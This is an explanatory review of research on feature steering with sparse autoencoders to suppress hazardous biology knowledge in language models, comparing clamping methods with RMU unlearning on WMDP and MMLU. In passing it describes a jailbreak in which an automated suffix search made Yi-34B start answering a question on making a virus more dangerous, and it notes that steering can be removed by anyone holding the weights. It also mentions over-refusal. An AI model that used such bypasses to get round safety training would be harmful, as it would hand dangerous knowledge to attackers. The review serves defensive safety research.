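# Feature steering as a way to stop language models discussing dangerous topics, and its drawbacks

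## How features are found and steered, and how suppression is measured

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal computations while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Researchers find a direction inside the model associated with a concept, such as virology or the Golden Gate Bridge, then push the model's internal state along that direction or away from it. Since 2024, several groups have asked whether pushing away from hazardous concepts could keep a model from discussing subjects such as producing biological weapons.

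Steering is of interest because existing safeguards can fail. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get round that training with specially built prompts (jailbreaks). Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users may put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). In principle, steering would act on the concept itself, however the user phrased the request. Nearly all direct tests of whether it does so in practice have used small open models, such as the two-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma.

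### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers called the token's activation. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because the model spreads each concept over many of them and uses each number for many concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore work from the hypotheses that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that it fits in far more directions than the list has numbers by keeping them nearly at right angles to one another. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept is present.

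A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to pull these directions apart. Its encoder measures how active each feature is, and its decoder turns the features back into an activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, computed the activity of feature $i$ on an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

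and rebuilt the activation as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's learned weights and offset for feature $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the feature's direction (of length 1), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Training minimises $\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are on for any one token.

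The reconstruction is never exact. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) write the error as $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ in $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$. Templeton's group trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 per cent of the variance may therefore lie outside every feature in the dictionary.

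Features are numbered but unnamed after training. To name a feature, Templeton and colleagues collected the passages on which it was most active and, for most features, had a Claude model describe what those passages had in common. For four features that were easy to interpret, they also had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the description fit the passage for about a thousand activations per feature, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, but weak ones matched less well. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

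That test checks whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppression depends on the converse, whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton's group found harder to measure. A bioweapons feature that stayed inactive in a tenth of passages about bioweapons could still be correctly labeled, but suppression that relied on it would miss those passages.

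The number of features found for a topic also depends on the size of the dictionary. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a topic that seems to have one feature may have several. Rare concepts may have none. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them among the 34 million. They estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion working features.

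A model can know about something even when no single feature represents it, because a combination of features can. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. A specialised laboratory procedure could plausibly be represented by a combination of ordinary biology features that each look harmless.

There are two main ways to choose features for suppression. Templeton's group mostly ran a few prompts on a topic, noted which features were active on all of them, and discarded those that were also active on unrelated prompts. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, ran hazardous biology papers and ordinary encyclopedia text through the model. They discarded any feature that was active on more than a set share of the encyclopedia tokens, such as 1 per cent, and ranked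 the rest by how often they were active on the hazardous papers. This method doesn't use feature labels, and the features that matter can look harmless. One that they studied closely, in the model gemma-2b-it, is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Their SAEs were also far smaller than Anthropic's, with about 16,000 features in the main one used in their tests of gemma-2-2b-it.

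### Turning a feature down

To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues split each token's activation into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term. They set the chosen feature to a new value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result.

A small example shows how the possible operations differ. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only three, $\mathbf{x} = (5, 5, 2)$, and the SAE has a virology feature with direction $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and activity 5 on this token. The feature then contributes $5\mathbf{v} = (3, 4, 0)$, and everything else (the other features, the constant, and the error) contributes $(2, 1, 2)$. On the next token the virology feature is off, and the activation is $(2, 1, 2)$.

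| Operation | Token with the feature at 5 | Token with the feature at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | (5, 5, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Adding −2**v** | (3.8, 3.4, 2) | (0.8, −0.6, 2) |
| Scaling the feature by −2 | (−4, −7, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Zero ablation (clamping to 0) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Clamping to −20 where the feature is active | (−10, −15, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Clamping to −20 on every token | (−10, −15, 2) | (−10, −15, 2) |

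Adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations works with any direction, including the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so it doesn't require an SAE. It shifts the activations at every token by the same amount. Scaling multiplies a feature's existing activity, so it has no effect on tokens where the feature is off. Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value regardless of the input. Templeton's group clamped on every token, while Farrell and colleagues clamped only on tokens where the feature was already active.

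Zero ablation can leave part of a concept in place. In the toy case, the ablated vector $(2, 1, 2)$ still has a component of $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$ along the virology direction. This remainder comes from other features and the error term, and later layers can still use it. This may be part of the reason Farrell's group found zero ablation ineffective and turned to negative values.

A negative clamp sets a feature below zero, which the encoder never does, so the SAE has no learned meaning for a value like "minus 20 units of virology". In the toy case, the token's activation ends up at $(-10, -15, 2)$, far from both activations that the model produced. If the model then fails to answer a question about viruses, it may have lost the use of a concept, or the change may have disrupted its later layers.

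Steering strengths are also hard to compare between papers. Templeton's group expressed them as multiples of the highest activation the feature reached on sample text. They mostly stayed between −10 and 10, and got nonsense at extremes such as 100. Farrell's group used plain activation values, so a clamp at −20 is a different strength in each paper.

### The bioweapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

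The hope of using feature steering against dangerous topics comes largely from Anthropic's May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. In its best-known result, Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and the model identified itself as the bridge. The cases in which they turned a feature down are more relevant to suppression. They gave the model faulty code and clamped a feature for code errors to minus five times its maximum, and the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the fault. When they clamped a feature for the AI-assistant persona to minus two times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. These are single examples that the researchers selected, so they don't give a success rate, but they do show that the features affect behaviour and don't merely accompany it.

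The 34 million features also include one for biological weapons, but exactly what it represents is unclear. The main text connects it with the *production* of biological weapons, while the appendix labels it as discussion of their *threat*. The sample passages read like general writing on why such agents might attract an attacker, rather than laboratory instructions. The appendix lists seven more features from the same dictionary on related subjects, including smallpox, bioterrorism and the accidental release of pathogens. Two of the seven have almost the same description, the modification of viruses to make them spread more easily or do more harm. Anyone trying to suppress the topic of biological weapons in this model would have to decide which of the eight features to turn down, and whether turning down all eight would be enough.

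In its announcement of the study, Anthropic wrote that such techniques might make it possible to "remove certain dangerous subject matter entirely". Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* expressed a milder, more general hope that amplifying or dampening features could change a model's behaviour very precisely. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) introduced a wider public to the prospect of AI programs that would be easier to understand and control.

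The study states that it has not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. It includes passages that activate the bioweapons feature, but no experiment in which the feature was lowered and the model was then asked about weapons. Its list of questions for later work includes which features would have to stay inactive for Claude to give no advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It mentions the claim that suppressing such features gives "high assurance" only as an example of something research might one day establish. Anyone who can steer a model can also strengthen a concept as well as weaken it.

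### Three different goals

Suppressing a topic such as bioweapons in a language model can mean any of three things: the model doesn't discuss the topic, it can't answer questions on it correctly, or it no longer holds the knowledge. Researchers often don't distinguish between these outcomes, though a method can achieve one without the others.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Li and colleagues asked Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, a direct question about making a virus more dangerous, and it refused. They then ran an automated search for a string of nonsense text to append to the question, and in fewer than 50 steps they found one that made the model start to answer. A model can also discuss virology at length and get it wrong. That might be acceptable to a developer worried about weapons, but it is a failure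 for one who wants the model to avoid the subject, and it is worse for a student than a refusal.

The strictest goal has a formal definition in unlearning, where researchers try to make a model lose chosen knowledge, or behave as if it had, while keeping the rest. They divide the training texts into a forget set, which covers the knowledge to be suppressed, and a retain set, which covers the knowledge to be kept. Ideally, according to Muhamed and colleagues, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers look for traces of the knowledge instead. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answers from the model's activations, or they fine-tune the model briefly and check whether the knowledge comes back (relearning).

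Steering alone cannot reach this strictest goal, because it changes activations and leaves the weights as they were. Farrell's group say explicitly that the original knowledge remains in the model. How much that matters depends on the adversary's access. Someone who can use a model only through a company's servers cannot remove the steering, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

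### WMDP-Bio and MMLU

Most of the benchmark evidence concerns the middle goal, making the model unable to answer. The standard benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants for more than \$200,000. It covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on the history of bioweapons, genetics, viral vectors, and research into pathogens with pandemic potential.

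A public list of recipe-like questions would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Some questions are quite innocent, such as what to conclude from the finding that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live close to people.

One piece of direct evidence supports WMDP-Bio as a measure of whether a model knows sensitive facts. The team had removed 122 biosecurity questions from the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was about as accurate on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This provides little evidence about whether a model could plan an attack or troubleshoot an experiment, and the benchmark's makers concede that multiple-choice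 questions do not test whether a model would pass the information on to a user in a helpful form. The evaluator usually takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable, without having it write an answer, so a model could score badly and still write freely about the topic.

Li's team used biology papers from the PubMed database as the forget set, including the papers the questions were based on. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but did not use it because their own method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. The results below show the drawback of that choice.

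Researchers usually measure damage to other abilities with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects.

Farrell's group used only four parts of the multiple-choice test: high-school US history, geography, college computer science and human aging. They chose subjects unrelated to biology and dropped those on which the model already did poorly. This is a reasonable check on whether steering has damaged the model in general, or its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. But it cannot detect damage to ordinary biology knowledge, so a method could erase the contents of a first-year biology course and still get full marks. The group also measured how much worse the steered model became at predicting 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

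### Why only some questions count

Gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly (44 per cent), but some of those must have been lucky guesses, since random guessing among four options gets about 25 per cent right. To exclude these guesses, which cannot be unlearned, Farrell and colleagues put each question to the model in all 24 orderings of its options and kept only the 172 questions that it got right every time. Muhamed and colleagues applied the same rule to the newer gemma-2-2b-it and kept 522. Both groups filtered their MMLU questions in the same way.

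The rule also guards against models that favour one letter. A model that always picks option A is right in only 6 of the 24 orderings, so it can never pass. After unlearning with RMU, a method explained below, gemma-2b-it developed this bias and chose option A on 62 per cent of questions, up from 25 per cent.

By construction, an unmodified model scores 100 per cent on the questions that pass the filter, while guessing would still score about 25 per cent. A fall to 50 per cent therefore means that the model now misses half of the questions it used to answer most reliably. A score of 50 per cent on the whole of WMDP-Bio would not show such a loss, because gemma-2b-it scored below that before it was modified.

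### RMU, the method to beat

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues published along with the benchmark, and later work on steering usually compares itself with it. RMU trains the weights. Write $\mathbf{h}(t)$ for the original model's activation on token $t$ at a chosen layer, and $\mathbf{h}'(t)$ for the activation of the model in training. RMU minimises

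$$\underset{\text{forget tokens}}{\text{average}}\ \lVert \mathbf{h}'(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \underset{\text{retain tokens}}{\text{average}}\ \lVert \mathbf{h}'(t) - \mathbf{h}(t) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction that stays the same throughout, $c$ sets the size of the push, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The first part drives the activations on hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, which the later layers cannot process. The second part holds the activations on ordinary text where they were. Only three layers need to change.

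An earlier version of RMU pushed activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's. After further tests, the team concluded that the effect came from the size of the push rather than its direction, so they made the direction random. This makes RMU similar to negative clamping. Farrell's group say their own method might work in a similar way, with the encoder detecting hazardous text and the decoder's vector pushing the activation out of its normal range.

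The 2024 results for three open models, in per cent of all questions answered correctly, were these:

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after | Mixtral-8x7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
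| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

Accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fell most of the way to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the MMLU average fell by at most two points. But in two of the three models, accuracy on introductory virology also fell to the level of guessing, which is not visible in the average. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, so nothing in the training separated dangerous virology from textbook virology.

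These yardsticks have lasted. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a paper on a new unlearning method from November 2026, still uses WMDP, Wikitext and MMLU.

Li's team suspected that RMU, which changes three layers, hides knowledge more than it removes it. Probes recovered little from the unlearned models, with accuracy only slightly above chance. But when the team fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions came back, so RMU doesn't prove that a model can permanently lose knowledge.

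## Experiments that clamp biology features whenever they fire

In October 2024, Farrell and colleagues published the first direct test of feature steering against hazardous biology. They clamped each chosen feature to a negative value on the tokens where it was active, whatever the rest of the prompt was about. They also tried multiplying a feature's activity by a negative number, which suppressed about as many answers as the fixed clamp but did more damage elsewhere, especially when they steered several features together.

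The group used two small chat models from Google, with a different SAE for each. For gemma-2b-it, they trained an SAE on layer 9 of the model's 18 layers, and about 20 of the SAE's 16,000 features are active on a typical token. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used a ready-made SAE for layer 3 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. About 59 of that SAE's features are active per token.

Google had trained the Gemma Scope SAE on the base version of the model, before its chat training, so Farrell's group checked how well it fitted the chat version. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.86 in the base model and 0.89 in the chat model. The SAE therefore fits the chat model almost as well as the base model, but it fits neither closely. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a rise of 0.89 means that the model typically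 gives the true next word only about 41 per cent of the probability it gave before. Steering can avoid this increase by adding the reconstruction error back, but clamps can't act on anything the SAE fails to capture.

### Choosing the features

For gemma-2-2b-it, the group ranked features by comparing hazardous biology papers with Wikipedia articles and took the top 10, 20 or 50. Ordinary biology is also common in such papers and rare in general prose, so this method would probably select a feature for cell membranes or immune responses.

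For gemma-2b-it they also tried a method that starts from the test questions. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct option minus its average score for the three wrong ones. The contribution of feature $i$ at a given token is then roughly

$$a_i = f_i \,\left(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activity, $\mathbf{v}_i$ its direction, and $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m$ the gradient, which gives the change in $m$ for a small change in the activation. For each question the group took the 20 features with the highest contributions, clamped them to −20, and checked whether the answer changed. They discarded features that cost the model more than a few unrelated MMLU answers. They also found it useful to check for the 3 to 5 per cent of features that greatly worsened its prediction of web text and suppressed nothing extra.

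This second method had slightly fewer side effects on gemma-2b-it, but it can pick features that suit those particular questions rather than the subject as a whole. The group also ran it with separate questions for choosing and testing, and concluded that the best way to select features remains unclear.

### One feature and one question

The clearest result in the paper concerns feature 9163 of gemma-2b-it and question 841 of WMDP-Bio, which is about antibiotic resistance in bats. The correct option, A, is that human activities exert selective pressure that makes bats more likely to carry resistant bacteria. The researchers clamped the feature to values from 0 down to −200 and recorded the probability of each option.

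| Feature 9163 clamped to | Effect on question 841 | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | A stays above 0.99 | none noticeable |
| 0 to −5 | very little change | very small |
| −10 to −15 | A weakens and C gains | very small |
| about −18 to −20 | C passes 0.99 | very small |
| below −20 | roughly constant | loss on web text grows by orders of magnitude but stays low; no MMLU loss down to −30 |

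Feature 9163 is the feature for natural selection and adaptation mentioned earlier, and has nothing to do with weapons. Its activity reached 10.88 on the WMDP-Bio text and 2.6 on a web-text sample of the same size, so the clamp at −20 is nearly twice as far from zero as the feature's highest activity in either sample. The clamp suppressed a harmless inference about natural selection. This is a proof of concept for steering, but not evidence that a model has a "bioweapons" switch.

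The feature is active mainly on the words of option A, the right answer, so that is where the clamp mostly applies. The model may have kept all its knowledge about bats but reject option A because it can no longer process the wording properly. In a conversation, where nobody supplies the right answer in advance, the clamp would take effect only if the feature were active on the question itself or on the first words of the model's reply. Farrell's group mention case studies with prompts that were not multiple-choice, but their paper gives no results for them.

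Nor does the steered model behave like one that doesn't know. Ignorance would spread the probability over the four options, whereas this model puts more than 99 per cent on a wrong one. The researchers distinguish between destroying knowledge, which should produce guessing, and exchanging it for a consistent wrong answer, and they are unsure which is easier or more desirable. (The effect also depended on the order of the options, and failed in 5 of the 24 orderings.)

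As a control, they clamped other randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but had large side effects. Only biology-related features changed the answer with almost no effect on the rest of the model.

### Why switching a feature off can do nothing

One explanation is the remainder in the earlier toy example, where switching off the virology feature left a component of 2 along its direction. Clamping the feature to $-c$ changes that component to $2 - c$. Clamping to zero therefore leaves the component at 2, which is still enough for the later layers to use. Clamping to −2 cancels it, and clamping to −20 makes it −18, a strong signal against virology that the unmodified model never produces. Feature 9163 shows the same pattern, with no visible effect until the injected signal is large enough and then a rapid change.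 Farrell's group did not test this explanation directly.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, that zeroing features removes a concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found every feature that represents it, whereas steering a few important features can change behaviour even when many others also represent the concept. They therefore use zero ablation as the stricter test of whether a dictionary isolates a concept.

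Finding every feature is difficult because of feature absorption. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an SAE can keep fewer features active by learning one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. A feature for words beginning with S might then activate on 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent. A feature for viruses could likewise fail to activate on one particular virus that has its own feature.

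The rest of the network can also make up for a missing signal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which knocking out one attention layer caused another attention layer to increase its effect. In 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offered an explanation for such compensation. They studied how four open models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied this signal on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component to the verdict closely followed a straight line,

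$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the slope was negative. These 52 already oppose the signal in the undamaged model, so when researchers weaken the signal, the opposition weakens too, which looks like a repair. Even fully inverting the signal didn't overturn the verdict in Gemma-2-9B-it, though the combined margin in favour of the right verdicts fell from 9.50 to 4.38. Beyond full inversion, the later components' response levelled off.

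If biology features behave in the same way, the model would compensate in proportion when a signal is removed, while a large enough negative push would exceed that compensation. This would fit Farrell's results, but Ahmad and colleagues used a different task and studied neurons and directions taken from the weights, not SAE features.

Zero ablation also failed in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), an experiment on a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training texts that warned against it. Clamping four suspect features to zero left the behaviour at 88 per cent, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. But multiplying the same features by two or five had no significant effect either. Perhaps the four features had little influence on the behaviour, in which case the failure is not evidence of redundancy.

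### Ten, twenty and fifty features

Clamping a feature can change the model's answers only to questions on which that feature is active, so Farrell's group next clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it, to values between −1 and −100. They compared the results with RMU at a range of settings. They report 1,522 usable questions out of 1,273 for this model, which is impossible. The figure is probably a misprint for 522, the count that Muhamed and colleagues give.

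Clamping reached levels of suppression similar to RMU's, and 10 to 20 features were enough to suppress a significant proportion of the questions. The side effects depended on how the group measured them:

| Measure of side effects | Clamping compared with RMU | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss on 50,000 tokens of web text | less damage | 10 did better than 20 or 50 |
| Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions | more damage | no clear difference |

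The measures probably disagree because loss is averaged over tokens and multiple-choice accuracy over questions. The selected features are rarely active on general text, so the clamp does nothing on most web tokens and the average loss barely changes. RMU, by contrast, changes the weights, which can shift predictions slightly on every token. A multiple-choice answer depends on the whole prompt, so a single misfire of the clamp on an important word may spoil it. If the clamp misfired on 1 per cent of tokens at random, a 100-token question would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one misfire.

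Real misfires should cluster on certain subjects. When Muhamed's group later re-ran Farrell's method, MMLU scores fell only on human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) suspected that faint feature activity was setting off the clamp too often, so in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* they raised the trigger threshold slightly above zero.

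The MMLU result matters more to a developer than the web-text result, because users notice wrong answers but not small changes in average loss. Farrell's group judged the side effects of clamping to be similar to RMU's or larger, and wrote that success would need a large change in either SAE training or the intervention method.

Farrell and colleagues' claim that clamping single features has "minimal side-effects" applies only to "domains other than biology", the only ones their side-effect questions covered. The paper's abstract includes this limit, but their abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, omits it.

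Some of the suppressed answers may not have depended on biology. The group found that the longest option is correct in 42 per cent of WMDP-Bio questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. When gemma-2b-it was shown only the options, without the question, it still chose correctly in all 24 orderings for 39 of its 172 usable questions (23 per cent), and in at least 20 orderings for 72. The effect of a clamp that disrupts the model's test-taking habits could therefore be mistaken for lost knowledge, and a model that has lost the relevant biology could still answer some questions correctly.

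### Does the injected direction matter?

Farrell's group also tested their idea that clamping might work much as RMU does. They still intervened when the original features fired, but pushed along the direction of another feature, picked at random from the dictionary. If any large push disrupts the model enough to make it fail, the swap should make no difference.

In gemma-2-2b-it, random directions suppressed the answers substantially less than the original ones and led to a higher loss on web text. But in gemma-2b-it, random directions suppressed the answers just as well as the original ones.

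In gemma-2b-it, clamping therefore seems to work much like RMU, with the encoder detecting biology and a push in an arbitrary direction producing the effect. This is compatible with the earlier control on question 841, in which randomly chosen features mostly failed, since those features also determined where the push occurred, a role the biology features kept here. In gemma-2-2b-it, the direction itself contributes something, so a specific effect on biological concepts is more plausible.

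It isn't possible to tell whether the models caused the difference in results, because the tests also used different layers (9 and 3), SAEs and ways of choosing the features. The answer matters because the main attraction of feature steering is that people can understand what it changes. If the direction is arbitrary, a feature's label describes only what the feature detects, and the intervention itself is as opaque as RMU.

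### Would a larger dictionary separate topics better?

Farrell's group suggested that wider SAEs, with more specific features, might do better. In principle, an SAE with a million features could have one for making a pathogen more transmissible, while an SAE with 16,000 has only a feature for viruses in general.

Karvonen and colleagues ran Farrell's method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to one million features. They based each dictionary's suppression score on the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy it could reach while keeping at least 99 per cent of the selected MMLU answers. Suppression worked best in the earlier layers. Scores were near zero at the latest layer they tested in each model, whatever the dictionary size.

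Their other tests give some reason to think that larger dictionaries could do harm. As dictionaries grew, reconstruction improved and individual features became easier to interpret, but feature absorption got worse. Larger dictionaries also did worse on a test in which the researchers zeroed a small set of features to remove one concept, such as gender, from a classifier meant to recognise professions. They suspect that large dictionaries split a concept into so many features that no small set captures it. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, mostly avoided this problem.

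The most systematic study of dictionary size, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, November 2026), found the opposite, at least for some models. The researchers taught three sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 invented author profiles from a benchmark called TOFU, then tried to suppress one author at a time while keeping the others. They trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features for every layer.

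They ranked features by average activity on the target author minus average activity on the others, and chose the top 50 to 500. Instead of clamping these to negative values, they damped them, multiplying each feature's activity by a factor between 1 (no change) and $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, with the strongest damping for the features most specific to the author. This is closer to zero ablation than to Farrell's method. They measured success by selectivity,

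$$S = \frac{\text{rise in loss on the author to forget}}{\text{rise in loss on the authors to keep}},$$

with a tiny constant added above and below the line for stability. A value of 1 means that both suffer equally. The averages over all layers were these:

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small (117M) | GPT-2 Medium (345M) | GPT-2 Large (774M) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
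| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Bigger dictionaries made suppression much more selective in the two largest models but slightly less selective in GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues attribute the gain to better separation, since damping the target author's features affects other authors less when fewer features are active on both. They measured separation by overlap, the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. They also reported how much the intervention raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. The arrows show the change from the 4K dictionary to the 64K one.

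| Model | Overlap, 2,048 most author-specific features | Overlap, all working features | Rise in perplexity, author to forget | Rise in perplexity, authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.885 → 0.995 | 0.960 → 0.964 | 94.3 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.972 → 0.455 | 0.902 → 0.805 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.899 → 0.468 | 0.902 → 0.801 | 20.6 → 108.7 | 12.7 → 21.7 |
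| Llama 3.2 | 0.909 → 0.739 | 0.944 → 0.331 | 8.2 → 132.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

The perplexities make the result look less encouraging. In Llama, the larger dictionary was about twice as selective, but it did nearly eight times as much damage to the model's knowledge of authors it was supposed to remember. The ratio improved only because damage to the target grew even more. In GPT-2 Medium, forgetting almost disappeared with the larger dictionary. The apparent gain in selectivity there also depends on the averaging method, since the ratio of the two median perplexity changes was 2.5 with the smallest dictionary and 2.4 with the largest.

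Separation doesn't fully account for the gains either. Among the 2,048 most author-specific features, overlap fell most in GPT-2 Medium, where selectivity improved only modestly. That measure is also hard to compare across sizes, since 2,048 features are half of the smallest dictionary and about 3 per cent of the largest. For the GPT-2 models, the researchers also reduced the coefficient of the sparsity penalty sixteenfold between the smallest dictionary and the largest, so the larger SAEs may have used a different number of features per token.

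The type of SAE may partly explain the conflict with *SAEBench*. Hatua's group used the plain ReLU type, which was one of two that improved with size on Karvonen's concept-removal test, although it started from the lowest scores of any type.

Invented authors are also an unusually easy subject to isolate. The models learned about them only in a controlled round of fine-tuning, and nothing else they learned depends on those facts. Hazardous biology shares its vocabulary, mechanisms and laboratory methods with ordinary biology, so a larger dictionary may not separate the two cleanly. Hatua and colleagues chose invented profiles to avoid this kind of overlap, and they list WMDP among the benchmarks on which others should test the trend.

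## Experiments that clamp features only when the whole prompt looks hazardous

Farrell's clamp acts on any token where a biology feature fires, so one stray word in a history question can trigger it. A developer could instead add a gate that first classifies whether the whole prompt is about the hazardous topic, and turn on the clamp only if it is.

Researchers had already used gates to steer refusals. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method with two directions. The first detects a topic by how well the model's activations line up with that direction, and the second then pushes the model towards refusing. *AlphaSteer* (2025) explains that the gate is needed because adding a refusal direction to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless ones too (over-refusal). In 2025 two groups applied gating to SAE features and hazardous biology.

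### A detector that clamps a different feature

In March 2025, Khoriaty and colleagues tested two variants of Farrell's method on the base version of gemma-2-2b, which Google had not trained to chat or to refuse, using the 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE for layer 7. They compared the hazardous papers with general biology papers instead of encyclopedia text, which should favour features specific to the hazardous material. The top five features had labels such as viral RNA, viral infections and the coronavirus pandemic.

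The first variant, Clamp Prime, is Farrell's rule with the trigger raised slightly above zero. Its best version clamped five features to −300. (The published list of edits for that version names the plain clamp, which triggers at zero, so the higher trigger may not explain its score.)

The second variant, Refusal Clamp, uses separate features for detection and clamping. It monitors ten features, and when any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets an eleventh, which an automatic labeller had associated with refusal, to −500. According to the paper's appendix, the trigger works token by token, so even Refusal Clamp is only a step towards judging the whole prompt.

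To compare methods with one number, the group first computed retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25},$$

capped at 1 and kept just above zero. They then combined the two tests into a score called Alignment:

$$\text{Alignment} = R_{\text{MMLU}} \times (1 - R_{\text{WMDP}}).$$

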